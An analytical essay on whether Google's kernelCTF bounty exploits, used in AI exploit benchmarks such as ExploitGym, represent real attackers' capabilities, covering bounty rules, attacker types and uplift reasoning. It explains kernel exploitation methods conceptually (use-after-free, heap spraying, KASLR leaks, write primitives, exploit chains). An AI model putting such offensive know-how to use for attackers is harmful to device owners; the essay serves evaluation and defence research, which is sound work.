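# Do bounty-program kernel exploits represent real-world attacker capability?

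## Kernel exploits, exploit chains and bounty programs

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls a computer's memory and devices and determines what every other program may do. A kernel exploit is a program that uses a bug in the kernel to take over that control. Spyware companies, states and criminals have used such exploits on other people's phones and servers. Google runs a bounty program for the Linux kernel, called kernelCTF, that pays researchers who use kernel exploits to break into test machines and then publish how they did it.

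Those publications are also used to test AI. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems in which AI systems try to turn known bugs into working attacks, and it takes some of its kernel tasks from kernelCTF. How much we can learn about real attacks from a good score depends on how closely the bounty exploits resemble the ones attackers use.

Linux runs on many kinds of machines, and Google (2022) listed its employees' computers, Chromebooks, Android phones, cars, televisions and its own cloud among them. Their kernels all start from the same source code, called the upstream kernel. Phone and chip makers then add vendor drivers, which are their own kernel code for running their hardware.

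Ordinary programs run outside the kernel, each in its own memory. To open a file or send data over the network, a program makes a system call, which passes control to the kernel. The kernel checks the program's permissions, does the work and returns the result. It keeps the records it uses for these checks in its own memory, which ordinary programs cannot access. These records include the user each program runs as. On Linux, the user with full powers is root.

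Local privilege escalation means going from an ordinary account or a confined program to full control of the machine. It is "local" because the attacker already has code running there. What counts as full control varies by device. On Android, a second layer of rules called SELinux restricts even root. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026), a study of exploits against Android kernels, therefore counted an attack as successful only if an ordinary app became root, switched SELinux to a mode that blocks nothing, and read a protected file.

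### An invented bug, from trigger to root

Many of the kernel bugs that attackers exploit are memory-handling mistakes. In a use-after-free, software releases a piece of memory for reuse but keeps using it. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's attacks, ranks this kind of mistake among the top routes into browsers and kernels. The following invented example shows how such a bug can give an attacker root access.

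Suppose a kernel lets programs watch files for changes. When a program starts watching a file, the kernel allocates a small piece of memory, the watch record, which holds a label and the address of a counter. Whenever the file changes, a background kernel task looks up the record in its list, sends the label back to the program and writes a new number at the counter's address. The bug is that when the program cancels its watch, the kernel frees the memory but leaves the record on the task's list.

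The bug is easy to trigger by canceling a watch and then changing the file. The background task then follows the stale entry to memory that the kernel has already freed. Usually the machine crashes or nothing visible happens, and an attacker gains little from either. To build the rest of the exploit, the attacker needs a primitive, a limited ability such as reading or writing kernel memory. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this step in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, using checking software that doesn't accept a crash alone. To pass a task on overwriting memory, for instance, an agent has to write a designated value to a piece of kernel memory that the checker monitors. The agents often caused a crash but failed to obtain a primitive.

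The attacker then tries to refill the freed memory. The kernel reuses freed memory for later requests of similar size, so the attacker's program makes hundreds of harmless requests that each cause the kernel to store something of the right size. One of these may land where the watch record used to be. This is called heap spraying, and *Take a Step Further* (2024) describes it as the predominant technique in Linux kernel exploitation. The background task cannot detect that the record has been replaced, so it treats whatever now fills the space as a watch record.

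The attacker would now like to choose where the counter's number goes, but does not yet know where anything is. KASLR places the kernel at a random position in memory each time the machine starts. *Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation* (2025) gives the number of possible positions on Linux as 512, and a wrong guess is likely to crash the machine. So the first refill serves to leak an address. The attacker fills the gap with some other kernel object, one that has a pointer to kernel code in the place where the label was. The background task sends this pointer back to the program as if it were the label. Every copy of a given kernel version has the same internal layout, so one such address gives away the position of the kernel's code and global data. (There are ways to find the position without any bug of this sort. The attack in *Demoting Security* timed a processor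 instruction and located the kernel in about 2.5 milliseconds on average.)

Once the attacker has the address, they trigger the bug again. This time the refill contains bytes the attacker chose, including a false address for the counter, and the background task writes its number to that address. This gives the attacker a limited write primitive that can write one small number per attempt. They can use it to increase the length the kernel has stored for a buffer that the program is allowed to read and change. Ordinary reads and writes then run past the end of the buffer into other kernel memory. *PrimSynth* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls kernel exploitation "a chain of dependent capabilities", and each step here did depend on what the previous one provided.

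After that, becoming root is fairly routine. The attacker's program finds the record of which user it runs as and changes it to root. From then on, the program passes the kernel's checks on what root may do.

Real exploits follow the same steps, with more complications. Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, took over the kernel of a Pixel 9 phone through BigWave, a vendor driver for video-decoding hardware. When a program closed its connection to the driver, the driver freed the memory that held the program's job, even if a background task was still using it. Seth Jenkins, who wrote the exploit, refilled that memory with socket messages, which made it possible to write 2,144 bytes to a chosen address. Jenkins didn't need to leak an address first, because a weakness in how Pixel phones arrange memory left the kernel's global data at a predictable location.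 The large write also damaged the memory around its target, so Jenkins used it to set up a cleaner way to read and write memory, using a method learned from an exploit that attackers had used against real targets. This is only one case, but it shows that a researcher's exploit and an attacker's can share a method for the later steps even when the bugs differ.

### The kernel stage in an attack on a phone

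In an attack on a phone, the kernel exploit comes late. The attacker first has to get code running on the phone, usually by having it process hostile data, such as a web page that exploits the browser or a message with a picture or sound file that exploits the software decoding it. The victim may not need to do anything. Google Messages, for example, automatically decodes incoming audio to transcribe it, as Project Zero (2026) pointed out in its first post on the Pixel 9. A flaw in an audio decoder can therefore let an attacker run code before the owner opens the message.

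This foothold gives the attacker little access, because browsers and decoders run in a sandbox that allows them few system calls and restricts their access to the rest of the phone. The attacker has to escape the sandbox and take control of the kernel, and can then install spyware that reads messages or listens through the microphone. This sequence is called an exploit chain, and each exploit in it starts from the access that the previous one gave. The part that takes control of the kernel is the kernel stage. One chain that Charrier and colleagues saw in the wild combined one bug each in Chrome's page-rendering process, a graphics library and the Linux kernel's timers.

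Sometimes a single step both escapes the browser's sandbox and compromises the kernel. Project Zero (2025) found a use-after-free in an obscure feature of Linux sockets, the channels through which programs exchange data. Chrome did not use the feature, but its sandbox on desktop Linux allowed the relevant system calls, so code running inside the browser could attack the kernel directly. Chrome has since blocked those calls.

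Security researchers use the term "reachability" for whether an attacker in a given starting position can run the vulnerable code at all. An attacker with an ordinary account can sometimes reach a bug that an attacker confined to a browser cannot. Reachability also depends on user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives an ordinary user administrator-like powers inside an isolated view of the system, which exposes kernel code that the user could not otherwise run.

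For the Pixel 9 chain, Project Zero (2026) estimated that it took eight person-weeks to exploit the audio decoder and three weeks to write a basic proof-of-concept exploit for the driver. The kernel stage was therefore roughly a quarter of the exploitation work. The team also estimated that effective KASLR would have added about six weeks, raising the kernel share to around half. These are one expert team's estimates for one phone, so the ratio is uncertain, but they suggest that an attacker who already had a working kernel exploit would still have had substantial work left.

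Some attackers don't exploit the kernel at all. Charrier and colleagues describe malicious image files that targeted Samsung phones and needed only a single bug in an image library to reach all the photos and videos on the device.

### Root on a server

Attacks on servers often start with simpler methods. The attacker logs in with a stolen password or uses a flaw in a web application to run commands. Either way, the attacker usually gets an ordinary account with limited rights and then tries to gain root access.

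A kernel exploit is especially useful against containers, which are packaged programs that each have their own view of the system but share one kernel with the other containers on the same machine. In 2022 Google reported that every successful break-in to its container service under its earlier bounty program, kCTF, had exploited a bug in the Linux kernel.

Attackers do not always need a kernel bug to gain root. Charrier and colleagues analyzed an exploit for a SonicWall appliance, a device that gives staff remote access to a company network. The exploit could bypass the login, and it then ran commands by sending the web application a malicious object. Finally, it gained root through a flaw in a helper service written in Python, so an attacker with such a flaw would not need a kernel exploit on that machine.

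### Zero-days, n-days and bounties

The SonicWall exploit also mixed bugs of different ages. Its last step used a zero-day, a bug that had no fix when attackers exploited it. The earlier steps used n-days, bugs that are publicly known or already fixed but still work on unpatched machines. N-days stay useful because of the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' devices. Shehada and Qian measured a median gap of 181 days for Linux fixes to reach Pixel phones, across eight cases.

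A bounty program pays outside researchers to find and demonstrate flaws in an organization's systems. Some programs hide a secret string, called a flag, where only code with full control of the machine can read it. A researcher who submits the correct flag has proved that an exploit worked on that machine, starting from the access the program provided. KernelCTF, which Google (2023) launched to replace kCTF for kernel exploits, offers such flags on Linux machines that Google hosts.

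In the program's instructions, Google tells researchers they can summarize the attack scenario as "unprivileged user can get root". On a server, an attacker would take this step after logging in with stolen credentials. On a phone, it corresponds to the kernel stage of an exploit chain, when the attacker already has a foothold on the device.

### Who the attackers are

Commercial surveillance vendors are companies that sell spyware or phone-unlocking tools, usually to governments. The vendor supplies the exploits and the client chooses the victims. State agencies also run their own espionage operations, with exploits they develop or share among themselves. Criminals are after money, mostly through ransom and extortion.

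Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. According to SecurityWeek, it attributed 42 of them to particular actors, including 15 to surveillance vendors, another three likely to surveillance vendors, and at least 12 to state espionage groups. Charrier and colleagues counted nine that criminal groups had exploited or likely exploited. This was the first year in which more zero-days were attributed to surveillance vendors than to state groups. The figures cover all kinds of products, from browsers to firewalls, and include only detected attacks, so they roughly indicate who is active but don't measure who holds kernel exploits.

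The groups also have different targets. Surveillance vendors concentrate on phones and browsers, and Project Zero cites "strong evidence" that exploit vendors already have kernel privilege escalation bugs for most Android devices. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to state espionage groups targeted security appliances and other equipment at the edge of a network. Criminals mainly exploited business software. In one campaign, extortionists spent months breaking into companies' Oracle systems, using at least one zero-day, and then emailed executives to say that they had stolen data.

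The groups also differ in how much exploit-writing they have to do themselves. A state agency or criminal gang may have to build an exploit or find one to copy, whereas a surveillance vendor's client buys the finished chain.

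## What it would take for bounty exploits to represent attackers

AI developers already use exploit benchmarks to draw conclusions about attackers. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview outperformed every other model on three exploit benchmarks, including ExploitGym. They took this as further evidence that writing exploits will require much less expertise once such models are widely available.

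That may well be true, but a score alone doesn't establish it. Suppose an AI solves kernelCTF tasks. To conclude that it gives attackers dangerous uplift, meaning that they could do much more harm with it than without it, we need six premises:

1. The bugs in the tasks resemble the bugs that attackers exploit.
2. The AI starts from a position like the one attackers start from.
3. The test machines have defenses like those on real targets.
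4. The tasks count as success what an attacker would count as success.
5. Attackers can make use of exploits for bugs that are already known.
6. Attackers lack kernel exploits, or the ability to write them.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) describe the steps between a benchmark score and a conclusion as spans of a bridge. One failed step can invalidate the conclusion even if the others hold.

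The premises also have to be true of the same attacker. Suppose known bugs are useful against neglected servers, but the criminals who attack those servers can usually gain root without a kernel exploit, and kernel exploits are scarce among small spyware firms, but their targets install patches quickly. We would then have evidence for both of the last two premises but still not have identified an attacker whom the AI helps. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes this as a general problem with AI evaluation, where people often combine the results of separate studies. Reynolds recommends checking whether each pair of studies being combined matches in what was tested, cases, conditions, outcome and time period.

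### What would refute each premise

To refute the premise about bugs, records of real attacks would have to show that attackers mostly exploit code that the bounty tasks leave out, such as vendor drivers, and that bugs in that code call for different methods. A difference in code alone would not be enough, because use-after-frees in unrelated code can lead to very similar exploits. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of AI agents that reproduce known kernel bugs, used kernelCTF partly because every bug in it is known to be exploitable, whereas general lists of Linux vulnerabilities include bugs that nobody has shown how to trigger. That is a good reason to test AI on these bugs, but it does not show that attackers have used them.

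The ordinary user account that kernelCTF gives researchers is closer to an attacker's position on a server than to one inside a phone's sandbox. Someone could test the premise that researchers and attackers start from similar positions by checking which bounty bugs can be triggered from inside an Android app or a browser's sandbox. If only a few can, the premise would be false for phones, though it might still hold for servers.

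The premise about defenses would fail if real targets had protections that stop the techniques in bounty exploits and that an AI able to solve the tasks could not get around. The most direct test would be to try to adapt a set of bounty exploits to a current phone and record how many work and how much effort each one took. The benchmark's settings also matter, because Wang and colleagues switched off the adjustable defenses, including KASLR, in their main comparison. They then turned these defenses on only for tasks the AI systems had already solved.

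A captured flag shows that an exploit worked at least once. Attackers may need more than that. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one attempt, which makes stability critical for exploits that people buy and sell. If buyers rejected most exploits that are good enough to win a flag, the premise about success would be false. A test can also be stricter than an attacker would be. ExploitGym does not count a flag as a success if the AI captured it through a bug other than the assigned one, but either bug would serve an attacker.

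Benchmarks built from published bounty exploits use n-days, which are bugs that are already publicly known. These benchmarks can represent attackers only if the patch gap, the time between a fix's publication and its installation on devices, is long enough for attackers to exploit known bugs. The long gap that Shehada and Qian measured for Pixel phones supports this premise, but evidence that the relevant phones and servers receive fixes within days would count against it. ExploitGym also gives the AI a program that triggers the bug, whereas an attacker who starts from a published fix would have to write that program first.

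The last premise would be false if attackers already had all the kernel exploits they wanted, or if something else limited them. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) gives an example from phishing. Language models could write phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. An industry group that tracks phishing recorded a sudden drop in 2023, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, though they acknowledge that criminals may just have been slow to adopt the tools.

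Those figures are too old to show how much current AI helps phishers, but kernel exploits could be a similar case if exploit vendors already have plenty of them, as Project Zero's evidence suggests. Cheaper or faster exploits might still lead to more attacks, so a full refutation would also have to rule that out.

### Fair sample, transferable skill, uplift

People often treat three claims about bounty tasks as one: that the tasks are a fair sample of real attacks, that skill at solving them transfers to other targets, and that this skill makes attackers more capable. Any of these can be true while another is false.

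A researcher who has won several kernelCTF bounties, all with bugs in Linux networking code, might take a job at a spyware vendor that needs exploits for phone graphics drivers. The researcher's past exploits would be a poor sample of the vendor's attacks, since none of them involved a graphics driver or even a phone. But the vendor would have good reason to hire the researcher, who knows how to turn a bug into a primitive and how to fix an exploit that works only one time in five, and who may be writing driver exploits within a few months.

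How much the researcher adds to the vendor's capability depends on the staff and exploits the vendor already has. A firm with twenty such researchers and a stock of unused exploits would gain little from one more, but a firm whose only kernel specialist had just left might have nothing to sell without the new hire.

A critic therefore can't refute the transfer claim just by showing that bounty bugs differ from attackers' bugs. Still, assuming transfer is less safe for an AI than for a person, partly because the AI may have solved some tasks by recalling published exploits. Reynolds draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that any set of observations fits several generalizations that disagree about the next case. An AI's bounty results might fit both "it can exploit kernel bugs" and "it can exploit bugs in Linux networking code when given a program that triggers them".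 We could not learn which is right from more tasks of the same kind, but we might from a few tasks on phone drivers.

Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a study in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known image classification test, with new pictures collected in the same way. The models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. If kernel exploitation works like this, we could use bounty scores to identify which AI system is best at attacking phones, but not to estimate how often it would succeed. This is only an analogy, though, and a phone probably differs from a bounty machine by more than one set of photographs differs from another.

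Estimating uplift from skill requires estimating how much the skill changes what attackers do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tries to do this for ransomware by linking scores on two hacking benchmarks to quantities such as the number of attacks each criminal attempts. The effect sizes are quite speculative because they were estimated by language models used in place of experts.

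Researchers could also skip the benchmark and measure uplift directly, by asking people with an attacker's level of skill to break into a current phone, some with the AI's help and some without. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use a definition of uplift that suits this experiment, in which the AI raises someone's performance to that of a more skilled class of attacker. They warn that these studies are expensive and that participants may not have a real attacker's motives or constraints.

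### Adjusting a score for the bugs attackers use

If the only problem is that the tasks have the wrong mix of bugs, there is a standard correction. We work out the AI's success rate for each type of bug, multiply it by the share of attackers' exploits that use that type, and add up the results:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here w₁ is the first bug type's share of attackers' exploits, s₁ is the AI's success rate on that type, and so on for all n types. The shares add up to 1, and S is the success rate we should expect on the attackers' mix of bugs. The following numbers are invented.

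| Bug type | Share of bounty tasks | Share of attackers' exploits | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networking code | 80% | 20% | 70% |
| Other core kernel code | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Vendor drivers | 0% | 60% | unknown |

The AI scores 66% on the bounty tasks because most of them involve networking code, where it does best. Networking code makes up only 20% of what attackers use, and other core code makes up another 20%. The AI solves 70% of the networking tasks and 50% of the other core tasks, so its score weighted by what attackers use is 20% × 70% + 20% × 50% = 24%. The tasks cover only 40% of what attackers use, and the AI solves 60% of that part.

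The other 60% of attackers' exploits use driver bugs, on which nobody has tested the AI. The bounty results are therefore compatible with an overall success rate anywhere from 24%, if the AI fails on all the driver bugs, to 84% (24% + 60%), if it succeeds on all of them.

If the tasks cover a share c of what attackers use and the AI solves a share s of that part, its overall success rate S lies between cs and cs + (1 − c). The width of this range is the share the tasks don't cover, here 60 percentage points. Adding more networking bugs would make the estimate of the AI's success rate on those bugs more precise, but it would not narrow the range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) derives the same kind of bounds for any data with missing outcomes.

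We can get a single number by assuming that the AI does as well on the missing bugs as on the others, which would make S 60%. Manski considers assumptions of this kind rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment, and in this example the drivers are not missing by chance. Assuming only that the AI does no better on drivers than on the rest is easier to defend, but it leaves S anywhere between 24% and 60%. Testing the AI on some driver bugs would be better. If it solved 10% of them, S would be 30%.

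The formula corrects only for the mix of bugs. The success rates still come from machines with the bounty's starting position, defenses and flags, so the rate against real phones could fall even below 24%. The attackers' shares are also uncertain, because they come only from detected attacks.

S is also a poor measure of uplift. An attacker may need only one exploit and can try the AI on many bugs, so an AI with a low S can still provide a lot of uplift. If the AI succeeds on 10% of driver bugs and the attacker has 20 suitable ones, the chance of at least one working exploit is about 88%, assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker who already has good exploits can get no uplift even when S is high.

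### What failure on bounty tasks would show

Suppose an AI fails the bounty tasks and its developer concludes that the AI can't help attackers take over kernels. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument. The developer chooses tasks that any AI capable of the real attack could also do. Failure is therefore reassuring only if the real attack is at least as hard as the tasks, while for success to be alarming, the attack must not be much harder than them.

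If phones have stronger defenses than bounty machines, an AI's success on bounty tasks is weaker evidence that it could exploit phones, but its failure is stronger evidence that it couldn't, because it failed against the easier target. If a bounty machine has experimental defenses that phones lack, failure there is weak evidence. An attacker may also have an easier route than the kernel. The malicious image files that Charrier and colleagues described needed no kernel exploit, so an AI could fail every kernel task and still help with an attack like that.

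It can also be hard to tell whether the AI was unable to do the tasks it failed. One success shows that it can exploit a given bug, provided it didn't copy a published exploit. But a failure could have many causes, and Wang and colleagues mention refusals, misuse of tools, bugs that may be impossible to exploit, and the limit of one two-hour attempt per task. The best AI system in their main test solved 157 of the 898 tasks, but all their runs together, including some longer ones, solved 239.

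Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar problem in sociology. In a 2017 competition, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades for a group of 15-year-olds, and all did badly. Such outcomes may still be predictable, because the data covered only about 4,200 families and left out some factors that mattered, such as support from people outside the immediate family.

Attackers may also have resources that the people testing an AI lack. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state training a model on its own private collection of vulnerabilities. They suggest setting the threshold for concern conservatively, so that a model below it would still not be dangerous if it performed somewhat better for an attacker than it did in testing.

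## How the kernelCTF rules decide what the corpus contains

How bounty bugs are selected partly determines whether they resemble the bugs attackers use. The kernelCTF corpus, meaning all published kernelCTF exploits, covers bugs that researchers could exploit on Google's machines and that Google would pay for, so it is not a random sample of Linux flaws. The corpus has shifted whenever Google changed the machines or the prices.

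### From kCTF to kernelCTF

Google made kCTF part of its bounty programs in 2020. Researchers attacked Google Kubernetes Engine, its container service, and the Linux kernel underneath. In November 2021 Google tripled the rewards, offering $31,337 for an exploit that used an already patched bug and $50,337 if the bug was unpatched or the technique was new (Vela, 2021, *Trick & Treat! Paying Leets and Sweets for Linux Kernel privescs*). Vela warned that the easiest exploitation methods would not work because the machines ran Container-Optimized OS (COS), a hardened system that Google uses in its cloud.

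Google planned to offer the higher rewards for at least three months and then kept raising them, to a maximum of about $91,000 in February 2022 and $133,000 that August. In February, Google (2022) still doubted that researchers would find a usable n-day for every upgrade of the machines. But by 2024, every kernel version in the two programs had a public exploit, according to the slides for *More Bang for Your Bug*, a Linux Plumbers Conference talk.

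In June 2023 Google reviewed the 42 kernel exploits that researchers had submitted. It had paid out $1.8 million, of which about $1 million went to exploits for io_uring, a fairly new Linux feature that lets a program queue many file and network operations instead of making a system call for each one. Over the previous year, 60% of submissions had exploited io_uring, including every submission that got past Google's experimental defenses. Google decided that only trusted components should use the feature. It disabled io_uring in ChromeOS and on its own production servers, and blocked Android apps from using it.

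If someone had built an AI benchmark from that year's submissions, an attacker confined to an Android app could no longer have used most of the bugs in it, however well the AI did on them. The benchmark would have been quite realistic for an attacker with an account on a server that still allowed io_uring. That attacker would probably have targeted io_uring for the same reasons the researchers did, its severe bugs and the strong primitives it offered.

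Google launched kernelCTF in the same announcement. The program moved the focus from the container service to the newest stable kernel and Google's experimental defenses, and it required researchers to publish their exploit code.

### What Google pays for

A kernelCTF exploit can target three kinds of machine, which Google calls instances. The LTS instance runs a recent long-term Linux kernel, the COS instances run Google's cloud system, and the mitigation instance runs a kernel with experimental defenses. Under Google's rules, rewards for the LTS instance start at $21,337. Google pays more if the exploit captures the flag in at least 90% of runs, works without user namespaces, or uses a zero-day. It can also pay a further reward for the same exploit on COS.

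The following table works out the total for two reliable exploits, assuming that each one wins on both LTS and COS.

| Part of the reward | N-day that needs user namespaces | Zero-day that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| LTS base reward | $21,337 | $21,337 |
| 90% reliability | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| No user namespaces | $0 | $20,000 |
| Zero-day | $0 | $20,000 |
| COS reward | $10,500 | $21,000 |
| Total | $41,837 | $92,337 |

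Avoiding user namespaces adds $30,500 to the total, because it earns the LTS bonus and doubles the COS reward. Using a zero-day adds only $20,000. So Google pays more for a bug that ordinary users can reach without the extra privileges of a user namespace than for one that nobody knew about.

Google wrote these rules when the LTS instance ran Linux 6.1, and by September 2026 it was running 6.12.96. The mitigation instance has changed too, since a reader's comment on the blog of the security firm Calif mentions a version based on Linux 6.6. The rewards seem to have stayed the same. Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) reports a reward of $92,337 for GhostLock, a bug that had been in every major Linux distribution since 2011. *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026) reports that a team at Seoul National University received the same amount for the Bad Epoll bug. Both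 rewards equal the larger total in the table. Google's stated maximum is $133,337, which leaves $41,000 for beating the mitigation instance and for new techniques.

Both bugs also matter on phones. Shehada and Qian had AI agents write Android exploits for known Linux bugs, and the agents' GhostLock exploit worked on a Pixel 9 and a Pixel 10. With Bad Epoll, an agent got an ordinary app to root on a virtual Android device but ran out of budget before passing the final test. Two bugs can't establish a trend, but the bonus would plausibly have this effect, because a researcher who avoids user namespaces to earn it ends up with a bug that more attackers can reach.

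### What the rules keep out

The largest gap comes from the hardware. Google runs the target kernels in virtual machines, and the LTS instance uses the same kernel settings as COS, which is a server system. These machines have no phone graphics chip or video decoder to attack, so a bug like the one Project Zero used in the Pixel 9's BigWave driver could never win a kernelCTF flag. In the formula from the previous section, bugs in phone drivers therefore belong to the share of attackers' bugs that the tasks don't cover.

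Google also disables parts of the kernel itself. The LTS instance has no io_uring, and from Linux 6.6 on it also lacks nftables, which filters network traffic for firewalls. Both remain available on COS, although an exploit that uses io_uring earns half the reward there. A researcher with an nftables bug can still get an exploit into the corpus, but for less money and on fewer machines. A drop in io_uring and nftables exploits in the corpus after these changes would not be evidence that attackers had lost interest in either subsystem.

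On the LTS instance, only the first submission for each kernel version wins, so a good exploit that arrives second may never earn anything. Google upgrades the version every two to four weeks on average, which allows 13 to 26 winners a year. New COS versions also come out every few weeks, and the same rule applies unless the exploit is part of a valid zero-day submission for LTS.

The upgrades also affect the age of the bugs. An n-day works on the LTS instance only until Google installs a version that contains the fix, so a researcher has to find the fix, write the exploit and capture the flag within a few weeks. Older bugs still work on the mitigation instance, which Google upgrades far less often, but an exploit qualifies there only if it works in at least 70% of runs and clearly bypasses the experimental defenses. A researcher can't get around a use-after-free defense, for example, by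 choosing a different type of bug.

Each bug can win only once per target. KAIST Hacking Lab's *One shot, Triple kill* used one patched bug against all three targets, so a count of captured flags would include that bug three times. Google also treats everything that a single patch fixes as one bug. The exception to the once-per-target limit is the reward for new techniques, which researchers can claim with a bug that someone else has already exploited.

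Researchers must publish their exploits to get paid. For a zero-day, a researcher captures the flag and sends Google a hash of the exploit, a short fingerprint that proves the file existed without revealing its contents. The researcher then reports the bug to the Linux kernel's security team and waits for a fix. Google recommends publishing the exploit 30 days after the bug becomes public, and it won't process the reward before then. By the time anyone else can read a kernelCTF exploit, the bug has a fix, even if it was a zero-day when the researcher captured the flag.

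This requirement probably keeps out the exploits that attackers value most. A surveillance vendor that entered its best kernel exploit would earn at most $133,337 and would then have to help Linux developers fix the bug that its product relied on. Some exploits also go to other competitions, and a bug already reported to a contest such as Pwn2Own no longer counts as a zero-day at kernelCTF.

Failed attempts don't appear in the corpus. Shehada and Qian's results suggest how much this could matter for AI. Their agents triggered 38 known Linux bugs from an Android app, ten of which already had public exploits, from kernelCTF or elsewhere. The agents built working exploits for seven of those ten, but for only ten of the other 28. They had no web access, though the model may have seen some of the public exploits in training, and with so few bugs the gap could partly be luck. Still, an attacker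 who gives an AI every new kernel bug should expect it to fail more often than it does on bounty bugs.

The publication rule makes kernelCTF very convenient for benchmark developers. Wang and colleagues found that each entry came with a working exploit, a description of the bug and an explanation of how the exploit works, and that Google supplied the exact kernel and its settings. They then had people and AI agents reduce each exploit to a short program that only triggers the bug. Real attacks rarely leave behind such complete material, which helps explain why benchmarks use bounty exploits.

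### Racing for a slot

The rule that only the first LTS submission wins led to races. Before connecting to a target, a researcher's computer had to solve a small puzzle, called a proof-of-work, meant to stop people from flooding the server with connections. Timothy Herchen has described how, in May 2025, he sped up solving the puzzle to help a team that already had a working exploit claim the next LTS slot before its rivals. The bug appears to be the one in Hexacon's *An RbTree Family Drama* (2025), a zero-day in the code that schedules network traffic, which earned about $82,000.

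Researchers probably optimized the connection puzzle because they expected others to arrive with working exploits at the same moment. This suggests that researchers had more exploits than there were slots, so the corpus undercounts what they could do. It also suggests that submission speed can decide which of several good exploits gets in, although that speed has little to do with how useful an exploit would be to a spy or a criminal.

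Other researchers choose a bug because someone has already published most of what they need. OtterSec's *OtterRoot* (2024) describes how, in March 2024, a researcher began watching for new fixes in parts of Linux known for exploitable bugs and quickly found one in netfilter, the framework that includes nftables. The researcher wanted to submit to kernelCTF and to find out whether someone could always have a way to gain root by moving from one freshly fixed bug to the next. An attacker exploiting the patch gap would work in much the same way, so the bounty gives researchers a reason to practice skills that would be useful for n-day attacks on servers.

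*I Missed One TLB Shootdown* (Anand, 2026) describes a September 2026 submission that was a hobby project to refresh skills from a training class. Anand wanted a bug that already had a public fix and a public program to trigger it, and chose one that let a processor core keep using memory after another core had removed it. Turning this into a full exploit still took a lot of work. Anand captured the flag and received submission number exp659, but exp609 had already taken the slot for that kernel version.

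The number 659 is far higher than the number of LTS slots, which would have been roughly 40 to 85 between June 2023 and September 2026 at Google's stated rate of upgrades. Many submissions must have targeted other instances, lost the race for a slot or never been published, so the numbering can't be used to count the bugs in the corpus.

### Which bugs researchers have exploited

Google lists every submission in a public spreadsheet, but researchers' own write-ups explain the exploits in more detail. Many recent write-ups concern networking code. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes a bug in packet sockets, which let a program send and receive raw network data. The bug dated from 2005, and the attacker needed a user namespace to reach it. Kim and Lee of the security company Theori won $81,337 with a bug in vsock, which carries data between a virtual machine and its host. The netfilter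 and traffic scheduling bugs are also in networking code.

Bugs in the core memory system seem to have been much rarer, at least at first. In January 2025, u1f383 counted only two that researchers had exploited in the program (*memory related cves exploited in kernelctf*, 2025). One was a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations overlap at the wrong moment. The two operations were moving a region of memory and advising the kernel on how to use it. Anand's bug, a year and a half later, was also in memory management. Bad Epoll takes its name from epoll, which programs use to wait for activity on many files or connections at once.

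We can't use these accounts to work out what percentage of the corpus targets networking code. Researchers give talks and write long blog posts about the exploits they find interesting, and a tenth routine exploit for the same firewall code may get only the documentation that Google requires. The most discussed exploits may therefore not represent the whole program.

The types of bug vary less than their locations. The packet socket, vsock and traffic scheduling exploits all relied on a use-after-free, as did GhostLock. Anand's exploit similarly used a whole page of memory that the kernel had reused while one processor core could still write to it. Race conditions were also common and caused the packet socket and vsock bugs. Use-after-frees are also among the main routes into browsers and kernels in real attacks, so the corpus may resemble those attacks more closely in the type of bug than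 in its location.

The types of bugs in the corpus also partly reflect how people look for them. The first exploit in Google's *Kernel Exploits Recipes Notebook*, a collection from the kCTF years, used a bug found by syzbot, Google's automated system for testing Linux, which publishes the crashes it causes. A researcher who starts from those reports will mostly see bugs that crash the kernel during automated testing. A flaw that grants the wrong permission without causing a crash may not appear there, even though an attacker might prefer it because exploiting it requires no careful manipulation of memory.

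### AI submissions and the 2026 bounty changes

By 2026 researchers had also begun to use AI to find bugs. A STAR Labs researcher used it to find a use-after-free in the traffic scheduling code, write a program that triggered the bug, and improve the timing of the exploit. According to STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), this saved time, though the AI's reasoning was still weak. The researcher entered the exploit in another contest, TyphoonPwn. Nebula Security found GhostLock with its own tool, Vega. If many researchers use such tools, the corpus will increasingly contain the bugs the tools are good at finding. Testing an AI on those bugs could then make it look more capable than it would on bugs people found by hand.

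AI has caused more trouble for bounty programs that accept written reports. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped taking reports of flaws in its own open-source software until 2027. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that most of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) recounts that Google had complained in March about AI reports of nonexistent bugs. The suspension doesn't cover kernelCTF, which has some protection against this problem because capturing a flag requires a real bug.

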